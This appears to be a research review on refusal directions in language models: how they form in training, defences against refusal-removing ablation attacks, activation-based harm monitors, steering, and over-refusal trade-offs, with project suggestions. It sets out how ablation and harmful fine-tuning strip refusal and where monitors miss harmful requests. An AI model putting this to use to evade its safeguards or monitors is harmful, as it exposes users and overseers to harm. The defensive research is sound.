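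- **Preference optimisation.** The developer supplies two replies to each prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy from the end of SFT, which limits how far the model drifts.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own replies, and training reinforces those that score well. The score can come from a learned judge or from an automatic check, such as whether an arithmetic answer is correct.

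Most developers release only the final model, or the final and base models. The Allen Institute for AI also releases intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, which are copies of the weights saved during pretraining and after each stage of post-training. Anyone with code from a replication can compute the refusal direction at each checkpoint and see when it starts to affect refusal.

### What the OLMo checkpoints show

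*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (August 2026) found a working refusal direction in OLMo-2-1B after SFT but not in the base model. The SFT checkpoint and the three later checkpoints each refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests, but ablation had a much larger effect on the later three.

The direction after SFT was closely aligned with the final one, so the later stages seem to change how much refusal depends on the direction more than they change the direction itself.

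Released checkpoints also differ in data and number of updates, so the comparison can't show that preference optimisation *causes* the stronger dependence.

For the larger OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the base model's refusal direction and the final model's. Noise doesn't explain the low figure, because directions estimated from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The similarity is still too high to be chance, since 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.07, so the base model contains a weak precursor of the final direction.

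The precursor reached its final form over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, but its similarity to the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so it did not grow into that direction as pretraining went on. In contrast, the part of the activations that encodes moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining. SFT rotated it by about 40 degrees, and the later stages did not rotate it further.

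### Why refusals might share one direction

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* traces the single direction to the first word of the refusals in the training data. Suppose SFT teaches the model to begin its reply with token r. At the last layer, one training step calls for a change in the activation proportional to

w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

Here w_k is the vector the model uses to score token k, and p_k is the probability it currently gives that token. The change points towards the vector for the refusal's first token and away from the average vector of the tokens the model currently predicts. If every refusal starts with "I", training pushes every harmful request, whether about fraud or malware, towards the same vector.

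To test this, the study took the finished OLMo-2-1B, made one tiny training step on the first token of a reply, recorded how the activations moved, and restored the weights. Steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards a harmful answer or random English words moved them the opposite way.

The result fits the explanation, but these steps start from a model that already has a refusal direction. They show that more refusal training would push along that direction, but they don't show that such training created it. Taking the same measurements during an SFT run from the base model would be a better test.

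### Controlled training experiments

A controlled training experiment starts several runs from the same checkpoint and changes only one thing between them. This can identify causes that comparing released checkpoints can't, but it usually requires smaller models and less data.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on replies that reason about safety before deciding whether to answer, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that needs no frozen copy of the model. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful jailbreak prompts the model answered, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts it refused.

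| Base model | No post-training | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 / 6 | 48 / 60 | 45 / 43 | 22 / 34 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59 / 0 | 44 / 36 | 39 / 1 | 3 / 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 / 17 | 35 / 62 | 37 / 24 | 19 / 32 |

The refusal directions differed too. In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning.

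The two kinds of SFT used the same mix of 20,000 prompts, so the comparison between them is fairly clean. ORPO needs a rejected reply for every prompt, so the team built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it. ORPO's lower rate of harmful answers could therefore come from the data as well as the objective. Small differences may also be noise, because two runs of one Gemma checkpoint under the same settings disagreed on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

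Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, intervened much earlier by changing the text used at the end of pretraining. They made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe replies. They then applied the same SFT and DPO to all six.

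After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. DPO then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The safety copy's refusal rate also fell less when the team replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

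Neither DPO nor the arithmetic training was meant to change refusal, so the drop in refusal was a side effect. Two models that look the same after SFT can therefore differ in how much refusal they keep after further training.

The order of the text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety and web text in opposite orders. On one set of unsafe requests, DPO lowered refusal by 34.8 points when the safety text came last and by 50.7 points when it came first.

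There are two reasons not to treat this as a ready-made defence:

- The benefit shrinks as the model sees more text beforehand. It fell from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion, where the variation between runs was larger than the effect, and to about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The team's tests suggest that the proportion of safety text matters. Keeping it at 1% of a 4-trillion-token run would take about 40 billion tokens.
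- The safety copy also refused more harmless requests and lost 0.9 points on general capability tests. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' replies were, so some of the retained refusal is plain caution.

The increase in over-refusal may be avoidable. When the team repeated the experiment on another model, Pythia-1B, the safety copy again kept more refusal, but both copies refused about 38% of harmless borderline requests.

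Nobody has explained what the safety text changes inside the model. Lu and colleagues measured activations along the refusal direction, but these measurements did not clearly separate the two copies.

### Varied openings and stable rank

If repeated openings concentrate refusal in one direction, varied openings should spread it out. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* measures the spread with stable rank. Take a matrix M with one row for each harmful request, containing that request's activation minus the average harmless activation. Then

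stable rank = (sum of the squares of all entries in M) / (the largest part of that sum that lies along any one direction)

Suppose two requests give the rows (4, 0) and (4, 0). The squared entries add up to 32, all along the first axis, so the stable rank is 1. If the rows are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the sum is still 32, but no single direction holds more than 16, so the stable rank is 2. In OLMo-2-1B, 60 harmful requests gave stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

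Stable rank also applies to the first words of the training replies, where it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", and 4 if the most common first word accounts for a quarter of the refusals.

The study then trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1 to 16 different openings. It stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the runs were comparable. With more openings, the stable rank was higher and ablation removed less of the refusal.

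That is encouraging for such an easy change, but the evidence is weak. With only 40 questions, each one changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. The runs also needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60%, and the effect of ablation changes during training. The test removed only a single vector, the attack against which a higher stable rank should help most. The paper describes varied openings as unlikely to be a complete defence.

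### Extended refusals

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three chat models to give longer and more varied refusals, intended to spread refusal over more directions. The training data paired 4,289 harmful prompts with refusals in three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and a short ethical reason. It also included 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

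The table gives the percentage of 550 harmful questions on which each model refused.

| Model | Original | Original, after ablation | Extended refusal | Extended refusal, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The original models lost 78 to 80 points, while the retrained ones lost at most about 9. A second automatic judge gave similar figures, the lowest being 89.3%. The training lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

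The cause is uncertain for two reasons. The judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so a reply that gave the neutral overview and never refused could still count as a refusal. The study also compared the retrained models with the originals, which had not been trained on the extra 4,289 refusals, so ordinary short refusals to the same prompts might have helped too.

If the method works as reported, the reason may be that extended refusals vary in their openings, rather than that they are longer. They begin with an overview of the topic, so their first words differ from request to request.

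### INSEP and its comparison of defences

Varied openings and extended refusals change what the model writes. INSEP, from November 2026, trains the activations directly. Ablation depends on a gap between the average harmful and harmless activations, and Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train the model to close it. They measure the gap along the refusal direction as

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

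where m₁ and m₂ are the average harmful and harmless components along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. With averages of 5 and 1 and variances of 1, d is 16/2 = 8. Moving the averages to 3.2 and 2.8 lowers it to 0.08.

The training adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a random batch of harmful and harmless prompts, and keep those that are easiest to tell apart.
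2. Recompute the refusal direction and adjust the new weights to lower d.
3. In the same adjustment, train the model to keep refusing what it refused before, to keep answering what it answered before, and to refuse even if its reply already opens with agreement.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal direction originally separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. After training, its AUROC was 0.488, about the same as guessing. Another weighted combination of the activations still separated the prompts with an AUROC of 0.999, so the model still represents the distinction, but the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts no longer captures it. A harm monitor that reads only this difference-in-means direction would probably fail on such a model.

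Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. ReFAT and ART train a model to keep refusing even with a refusal direction removed. AMRA moves the refusal signal to random directions and adjusts later layers to read it there. RR redirects the activations of harmful requests, LAT trains against disturbances to the activations, and Booster protects against harmful fine-tuning.

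Each defended model faced five adaptive tests, most of which adjust the intervention to the model and keep the version that works best. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. The team also measured over-refusal, MMLU accuracy, and whether replies were coherent and addressed the question. The overall score is

(1 − harm) × (the lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept)

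Taking the lowest of the three behaviour scores stops a defence from hiding a serious fault behind good results elsewhere.

| Defence | Average harm | Highest over-refusal on any model | Lowest share of direct replies on any model | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 10% | 98% | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 22% | 94% | 0.80 |
| AMRA | 0.16 | 46% | 17% | 0.38 |
| LAT | 0.23 | 87% | 27% | 0.52 |
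| RR | 0.31 | 25% | 63% | 0.56 |
| ART | 0.35 | 17% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 30% | 12% | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.59 | 7% | 97% | 0.39 |

A model can easily achieve low harm by refusing too many requests. LAT brought harm down to 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B, which would rank it first on harm alone, but the model also refused 87% of harmless borderline requests.

INSEP's lead is large, but its own developers designed the benchmark and ran every defence. They used the published default settings for the other methods. When they searched 100 configurations of RR on Qwen2.5-7B, one raised RR's overall score from 0.46 to 0.76, still below INSEP's 0.86. The tests also used many of the same public prompts as INSEP's training, though harm was equally low in a check on one model with unrelated prompts.

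More seriously, none of the tests involved optimising a new direction against the defended model itself, and the paper doesn't claim that INSEP would withstand such an attack. The comparison did not include extended-refusal training.

On Qwen2.5-7B, harm after ordinary ablation was 0.80 with no defence, 0.05 with INSEP's full training, and 0.43 when everything that targets separability was removed from that training. So nearly half of the improvement came from training the model on its own refusals and answers. This strengthens the suspicion that extended-refusal training works partly because of the extra refusals, whatever their form.

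### Whether protection survives more training

People often fine-tune open-weight models, so a defence that disappears after the next training run is of limited use. Brugere and colleagues briefly trained each defended version of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful examples. Harm scores then ranged from 0.71 to 0.79, with INSEP at 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. On this evidence, none of the seven defences protects against someone who deliberately retrains the model.

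Harmless training might also weaken these defences, which matters to many more users. A company might fine-tune a defended model on customer-service conversations and lose the protection without noticing. Lu and colleagues showed that training on arithmetic alone can remove much of a model's refusal behaviour, but they did not test models with these defences. Neither the INSEP paper nor the extended-refusal paper reports how harmless fine-tuning affects its defence.

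### What one GPU can do

Some of this work is too large for one person. The INSEP comparison involved up to 168 training runs, with seven defences, eight models and three random seeds. Nguyen and colleagues fully fine-tuned models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, which isn't feasible on a single ordinary GPU. But they released their models and code, so a newcomer can analyse the results without repeating the training.

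Several open questions fit on one GPU with a model of about 1 billion parameters:

- **When the direction appears.** Run SFT from the OLMo-2-1B base model, save frequent checkpoints, and compute the refusal direction at each one. Repeating the run with varied openings would test the first-word explanation while the direction forms.
- **What late safety text changes.** Lu and colleagues used two large GPUs, but they still saw a clear effect with 50 million tokens, a tenth of the main amount. A smaller version could compare the web and safety copies internally before and after DPO.
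- **What a defence costs.** Retrain one defence on one or two small models and measure over-refusal and capability. Extended-refusal training is the obvious candidate, since its over-refusal is unknown. INSEP would need retraining as well, because its developers released no defended models.
- **Whether protection survives harmless fine-tuning.** Train a defended model on arithmetic or another harmless task, then measure refusal again with and without ablation.

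One experiment could cover the last two questions and also separate the explanations for extended refusals. It uses the same harmful prompts and the same helpful examples in four training sets, which differ only in the refusals:

| | Same opening every time | Varied openings |
|---|---|---|
| **Short refusal** | Ordinary refusal training | Tests variety alone |
| **Long reply with overview and reason** | Tests length alone | Closest to the published method |

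If variety protects refusal, both versions with varied openings should keep more of it after ablation. If length protects it, both long versions should keep more. If extra refusal training explains most of the effect, all four versions should keep about the same amount, and clearly more than the original model.

Training each of the four versions with three random seeds takes 12 short runs. With 550 test questions, the margin of error on the difference between two refusal rates is at most about six percentage points, before counting variation between seeds. The versions should refuse at similar rates before ablation, because a model that starts with a higher refusal rate has more room to drop. The experimenter should also label explicit refusals, harmless replies that don't refuse, harmful answers and broken text separately, which the original study did not do.

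The standard 2024 ablation is enough for a first comparison, but a version that does well on this fixed test would still need adaptive tests before anyone relied on it as a defence.

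## Using the direction in harm monitors and selective steering

A developer can also use internal directions without retraining the model, either to detect harmful requests or to change the model's replies. Detection attracts many newcomers. Models sometimes answer requests they should refuse, and a harm monitor could block those replies if it can still detect from the activations that the request is harmful. This would take almost no extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

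A harm monitor's signal has to stay high when the model fails to refuse a harmful request. A monitor that reads the refusal direction may not meet this condition, since its signal could drop on exactly those requests.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of harm separate from refusal by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token, just before the reply begins.

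Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues used the model's mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered had activations close to those of other harmful requests. Just before the reply, their activations were closer to those of harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the first position encodes harmfulness and the second encodes the decision to refuse.

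They then computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of each request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests made models refuse, so refusal rates could not distinguish the two directions. The team therefore asked the model whether each request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers.

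For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader of the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas a model that was refusing would decline to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction may work more shallowly, by promoting words that express refusal.

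Harmful requests are a better test because the model normally answers "Certainly". In the examples Zhao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard on the first position. It compares a new request with the average harmful and the average harmless activation at each layer:

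score = average over layers of [cos(x, m₁) − cos(x, m₂)]

Here x is the request's activation, m₁ is the average activation for harmful requests and m₂ is the average for harmless ones. Latent Guard flags the request if the score is zero or more. For example, if x has an average similarity of 0.7 to m₁ and 0.6 to m₂, the score is 0.1 and the request is flagged.

Latent Guard was 75% accurate in Qwen2 on harmful requests presented with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier. The harm signal also changed little when the team fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. This is a limited advantage, because fine-tuning the model doesn't affect a separate text classifier either.

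### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

Any monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall, so a fair comparison must hold the false-alarm rate fixed. The model's own refusals can serve as the baseline.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and refuses 30 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones. A monitor flags 50 harmful and 20 harmless requests, so it catches more harmful requests than the model but raises four times as many false alarms. To compare the two at the same false alarm rate, the experimenter raises the monitor's threshold until it flags only 5 harmless requests. If it now flags 25 harmful ones, it is worse than relying on the model to refuse.

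In October 2026, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar made this comparison on 15 open-weight models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested 38 readers, which are methods that turn activations into a harm score. These included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and refusal directions, with various training sets and at both token positions.

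The test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests with misleading wording. Some harmful requests included a respectable-sounding justification, and some harmless ones contained alarming words, such as a request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. The misleading wording was necessary because almost any monitor works on ordinary requests. On requests like those in training, the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and a classifier that only counts words reached 0.96 to 0.98.

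The typical model refused 32% of the reworded harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests when it read the end of the request. It did worse than the model's own refusals in 13 models and better in none.

The same formula applied just before the reply caught 44% and did better than the refusal in 12 models. The 44% and 32% are medians across models. The median gain within a model was about 7 percentage points, which is smaller than the gap between those medians.

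### What the text alone reveals

Mishra and colleagues also trained classifiers on the request text alone. The simplest used TF-IDF, which counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to those that are rare in other requests. It distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than the published version of Latent Guard did in every model. Its AUROC was 0.75, compared with a median of 0.62 for Latent Guard.

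Latent Guard's published recipe uses 100 training examples per class, while the word-frequency classifier had 2,000. Giving Latent Guard the same 2,000 examples per class raised its AUROC only to 0.65. The table compares it with other monitors when those that use activations read them at the end of the request. All the monitors except Llama Guard 3 had the same training examples.

| Monitor | Input | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at the model's false-alarm rate |
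|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural network | Activations | 0.81 | 36% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.79 | 33% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 40% |

Sentence embeddings are vectors that summarise a text's meaning, produced by a separate small model. The probes did about as well as the classifiers that used these embeddings, so most of what the probes detected was probably available from the text.

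The one clear exception was harmful requests with persuasive justifications. On these, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the matching sentence-embedding classifier, and the probe was ahead in all 15 models.

The comparison also helps explain Llama Guard 3's poor result in the 2025 paper. Persuasive wording barely affected how well Llama Guard 3 ranked requests, but it pushed many scores below the standard threshold. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged. When Mishra and colleagues matched the false-alarm rates, Llama Guard 3 beat the published Latent Guard in every model.

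### Whether a monitor only repeats the model's decision

A monitor that reads the direction just before the reply catches more harmful requests, but the signal there may only show that the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues tested this with requests that one model in a pair refused and the other answered.

Suppose models A and B both use the same text classifier, so each request has one score. If requests that A refused outscore requests that B refused 70% of the time, then the reverse happens 30% of the time. The statistic is

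(share for A) + (share for B) − 1 = 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0

If each model has its own activation monitor, and each monitor scores its own model's refusals higher 70% of the time, the result is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. A positive value means the scores track each model's own decisions.

Latent Guard scored 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. For comparison, the probability that the model's first word would be a typical refusal opening scored 0.49. Across all 38 readers, those scoring 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points over the model's refusal, while the rest, which all scored 0.25 or more, gained 4 to 10 points.

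Just before the reply, an ordinary refusal direction also caught as many harmful requests as Latent Guard. A score can catch harmful requests that the model didn't refuse because it can also show that the model nearly refused.

Some of the gain came from labelling replies by searching for stock refusal phrases, which counts refusals worded differently as answers. At the median, the reader flagged 94% of the harmful requests that the model refused and 18% of those counted as answered. In an audit of 135 replies counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals without a listed phrase. The audit didn't single out the requests that the reader had flagged, so the share of those that received harmful help is unknown.

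In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) likewise found that both text-based and activation-based monitors are worst at catching the harmful requests that models answer.

These results don't rule out better monitors. Mishra and colleagues tested only simple readers at two positions, and they set each threshold using about 24 harmless requests per model. They also tried Jev, a commercial classifier that classifies requests using a written definition of harm. It caught 67% of the harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate, so the wording does not hide the harm completely.

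*HARC* (2026) also finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and fine-tunes models to couple them, which is an option for developers who can retrain the model. If this works on new kinds of requests, the model should refuse more reliably when it recognises harm, so developers should have less need for a monitor.

### The capability cost of steering

Steering can make a model refuse more harmful requests, but it can also damage unrelated abilities. In an early example, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) identified a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active while Phi-3 Mini refused a request, then held it at a high value for every input. The table gives percentages, including scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

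| Intervention | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Moderate steering | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Strong steering | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The model never refused a benchmark question, so over-refusal does not explain the lower MMLU and GSM8K scores. The system prompt baseline cut the average success rate of multi-turn attacks from 56% to 29%, while strong steering cut it to 33%. The system prompt also barely affected the benchmark scores.

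Later work suggests that such large losses are avoidable. *CorrSteer* (2025) measures side effects directly and reports that steering with sparse autoencoders causes fewer of them than fine-tuning does at similar accuracy. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that, with a better way of labelling features, this kind of steering performs as well as a fine-tuning baseline, though the result is not specific to refusal.

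The choice of feature seems to matter more than the general quality of the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 autoencoders at one layer. Neither the number of active features nor the reconstruction error reliably predicted the trade-off between safety and usefulness. A newcomer who wants to improve this trade-off should therefore measure it directly.

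Another remedy is to steer only when necessary. *REINS* (2026) counts a method as successful only if it changes the intended replies and leaves unrelated ones alone. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a steering rule under a constraint meant to leave harmless inputs almost unchanged.

### Steering against over-refusal

Reducing over-refusal is harder than increasing refusal, because removing the general refusal direction also removes correct refusals. When Maskey and colleagues removed it from Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal on tasks such as translating a sentence that mentions violence fell from 55% to 25%, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%.

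They attribute this to geometry, since the general direction is similar across harmful requests while the direction associated with mistaken refusals changes with the task. A method that adapts to the task eliminated over-refusal in their test, but it also lowered correct refusals from 65% to 30%, which would be unacceptable in most products. The samples were small, with 48 mistaken refusals from two tasks and 75 correct ones.

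The same trade-off appears in models that take audio. *AOR-Bench* (2026) finds that steering reduces over-refusal somewhat but can also reduce correct refusals.

As with Joad and colleagues' category directions, a fairer test would compare over-refusal when each method refuses the same share of harmful requests, say 90%. A method that can't reach that rate is not a candidate for use. The baseline should be a system prompt that tells the model to judge the task and not just the sensitive words in it.

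### Adding an alternative to a refusal

Refusals can also be more useful. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, steer models to refuse a harmful request and then explain why or offer a safe alternative. The method has three steps:

1. Compare the activation at the end of the prompt with a refusal direction at every layer. Steer only if the average cosine similarity is positive.
2. Compute a second direction by subtracting the average activation for bare refusals from the average for refusals with a reason and an alternative. Remove any part that lies along the refusal direction.
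3. Add both directions while the model writes, gradually weakening the first and strengthening the second.

The strengths at token i are

refusal strength = a(1 − √(i/T)) and alternative strength = b(1 + √(i/T))

where a and b are the starting strengths and T is the maximum length. With T = 512, the refusal strength has halved by token 128, while the alternative strength has risen by half. The reply should therefore begin as a refusal and become more helpful as it goes on.

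On harmful requests, ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama-3.1 replies that contained a safe alternative from 22% to 61%. The share of alternatives that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because the model offered many more alternatives, the share of all replies with an unsafe one rose from about 2% to 13%. Qwen2.5 already offered safe alternatives in 84% of its replies, and ALTSTEER did not improve on that.

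Selective steering protected unrelated abilities. Llama's GSM8K score stayed at about 74%, whereas an older method, CAST, reduced it to 0.4%. CAST's test for harmful inputs also flagged many mathematics questions, so CAST wrongly steered the model on them.

ALTSTEER decides whether to steer by measuring how close the model is to refusing, so it probably stays inactive on many harmful requests that the model is ready to answer. Consistent with this, Llama's refusal rates changed by at most 1.2 points on the four harmful benchmarks. The method mainly improves refusals that the model would have made anyway.

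The main comparison also lacks a simple baseline, the system prompt that Kwon and colleagues used to compute the second direction. That prompt asks for a short refusal, a reason and a safe alternative, and it might work nearly as well by itself. They acknowledge that rewriting replies afterwards may give better results, though it requires another call to the model.

### Using text directions in models that take images

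Unsafe images are harder to collect than unsafe text, so a refusal direction that transfers from text to images would save work. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested this transfer on models that take both text and images. The text direction increased refusal of unsafe images, but in some layers it also caused the models to refuse many safe ones.

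The cause was a component that all images share, regardless of their content. Suppose safe images average 5 along the refusal direction and unsafe ones 9, while harmless text averages 1. Even safe images then look, on average, more like harmful requests than harmless text does. The researchers estimated the shared component by averaging activations for randomly coloured images with no content. If that average is 6 along the refusal direction, subtracting it leaves −1 for safe images and 3 for unsafe ones.

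The method, MARS, steers only when the corrected value is positive. It also limits steering strength and uses text data to choose the layer. The table shows the percentage of images each model refused to describe and its accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. Each cell gives the figures before and after steering.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
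|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 / 43.3 | 0.1 / 1.3 | 39.8 / 39.8 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 / 68.1 | 0.1 / 7.3 | 50.1 / 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2 / 70.4 | 0.5 / 10.3 | 51.3 / 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 / 78.5 | 0.1 / 2.2 | 50.8 / 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9 / 51.1 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 50.8 / 38.2 |

Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99% of safe images. The method also worked on video, though unevenly. On a set of unsafe videos paired with innocent-looking prompts, refusals rose from 29% to 88% in Qwen3-VL but only from 5% to 12% in InternVL 3.5.

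Qwen3.5's loss of more than 12 points on MMMU is a serious exception. D'Incà and colleagues attribute it to modest over-refusal, but the model refused less than 1% of the safe images. Either MMMU's exam questions trigger the steering more often than ordinary images do, or the steering lowers accuracy on them in some other way. Checking how often MARS steers on MMMU and reading the wrong answers would show which.

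When a model should refuse also depends on the product. A content moderator may need a description of an unsafe image, while a narrow customer-service tool should decline many harmless requests. *Steering to Say No* (2026) steers image-and-text models to refuse questions outside a chosen scope, and reports that they rarely refuse questions within it.

### Monitor and steering projects worth starting

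A monitor project is worth starting if it specifies which failure the monitor should catch and the monitor beats a text classifier on requests unlike those in its training data. The project should also show that the monitor's signal carries information beyond whether the model will refuse. Training another probe on standard harmful and harmless prompts would meet none of these conditions, since nearly every method already scores close to 100% on those prompts.

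The most promising lead is the linear probe's advantage over the sentence-embedding classifier on persuasively worded requests. The probe was mostly independent of the models' decisions, with a score of 0.09 on the disagreement test, but the test set had no harmless requests with similar persuasive justifications. A newcomer could write these, set the threshold on them, and see whether the probe still beats the classifier. If it does, the activations contain useful information that the classifier misses; otherwise, the probe may have been reacting to the persuasive style.

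Another project would relabel existing replies by judging each one in full instead of searching for stock phrases. Mishra and colleagues released the code, data and labels needed to do this. If many of the "answers" the reader flagged just before the reply turn out to give harmful help, the reader does catch real failures. Mishra and colleagues list this among the results that would contradict their conclusion, so it makes sense to ask whether they have already started relabeling.

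For steering, the best first project is probably the matched over-refusal comparison. It needs one model, a few everyday tasks, and a system prompt as the baseline. The experimenter should choose the steering strength on some tasks and test it on others, because Maskey and colleagues' results suggest that a direction from one task may not work on another. The test should also include ordinary mathematics and knowledge questions, because CAST failed on those.

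## Fitting the project to limited time and computing power

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* began as a two-week sprint in the training phase of MATS, a mentoring programme. That was too little time to work out how a language model decides to refuse, so the two researchers asked only which early features strengthen the refusal direction. The project was feasible mainly because they could reuse a lot of existing work.

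### Cutting a question down

The researchers computed the refusal direction with the 2024 method, so they didn't have to justify a new one. They downloaded a pre-trained sparse autoencoder and chose a model with only about 2.6 billion parameters. Their remaining task was to find which of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features matter for a given prompt.

A gradient makes that cheap. Let m be the component along the refusal direction at layer 15. The gradient g records how much m changes for a small change in each number of the layer-5 activation. Adding an amount s of a feature with vector d then changes m by approximately

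s(g·d)

With g = (2, −1), d = (1, 0) and s = 3, the change is 6. One backward pass through the model gives g, and one dot product per feature gives the ranking. Testing the features one at a time would take about 16,000 runs per prompt.

The approximation holds only for small changes, so the researchers also added the top features at full strength and read the replies. Adding a feature for sexual content made the model refuse to suggest a strategy for hugging someone. Adding a feature for scams made it refuse a question about getting a client to pay. Randomly chosen features changed m much less.

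The refusals also mentioned the added concept. A reader of the post objected that this is weak evidence of what caused them, because models often decide to refuse before they write a justification. That objection doesn't apply to the measurements of m.

Written as a plan, the sprint has four parts:

- **Claim.** Adding the features that the gradient ranks highest at layer 5 makes the model refuse harmless requests.
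- **Model.** Gemma-2-2b.
- **Comparison.** The highest-ranked features against random ones.
- **Stopping rule.** The end of the second week.

A stopping rule should also say which results would be a reason to stop. Here, the rule could have been to stop if the top features for the first prompt changed m no more than random features did.

Bau Lab's *Finding a Good Research Question*, a guide for an interpretability course, recommends using the smallest open model that still shows the behaviour. It also recommends spending the first few hours looking for "signs of life", meaning internal structure that plausibly relates to the question. If everything looks like noise, the tools or the hypothesis may be wrong, or current methods may be inadequate for the problem.

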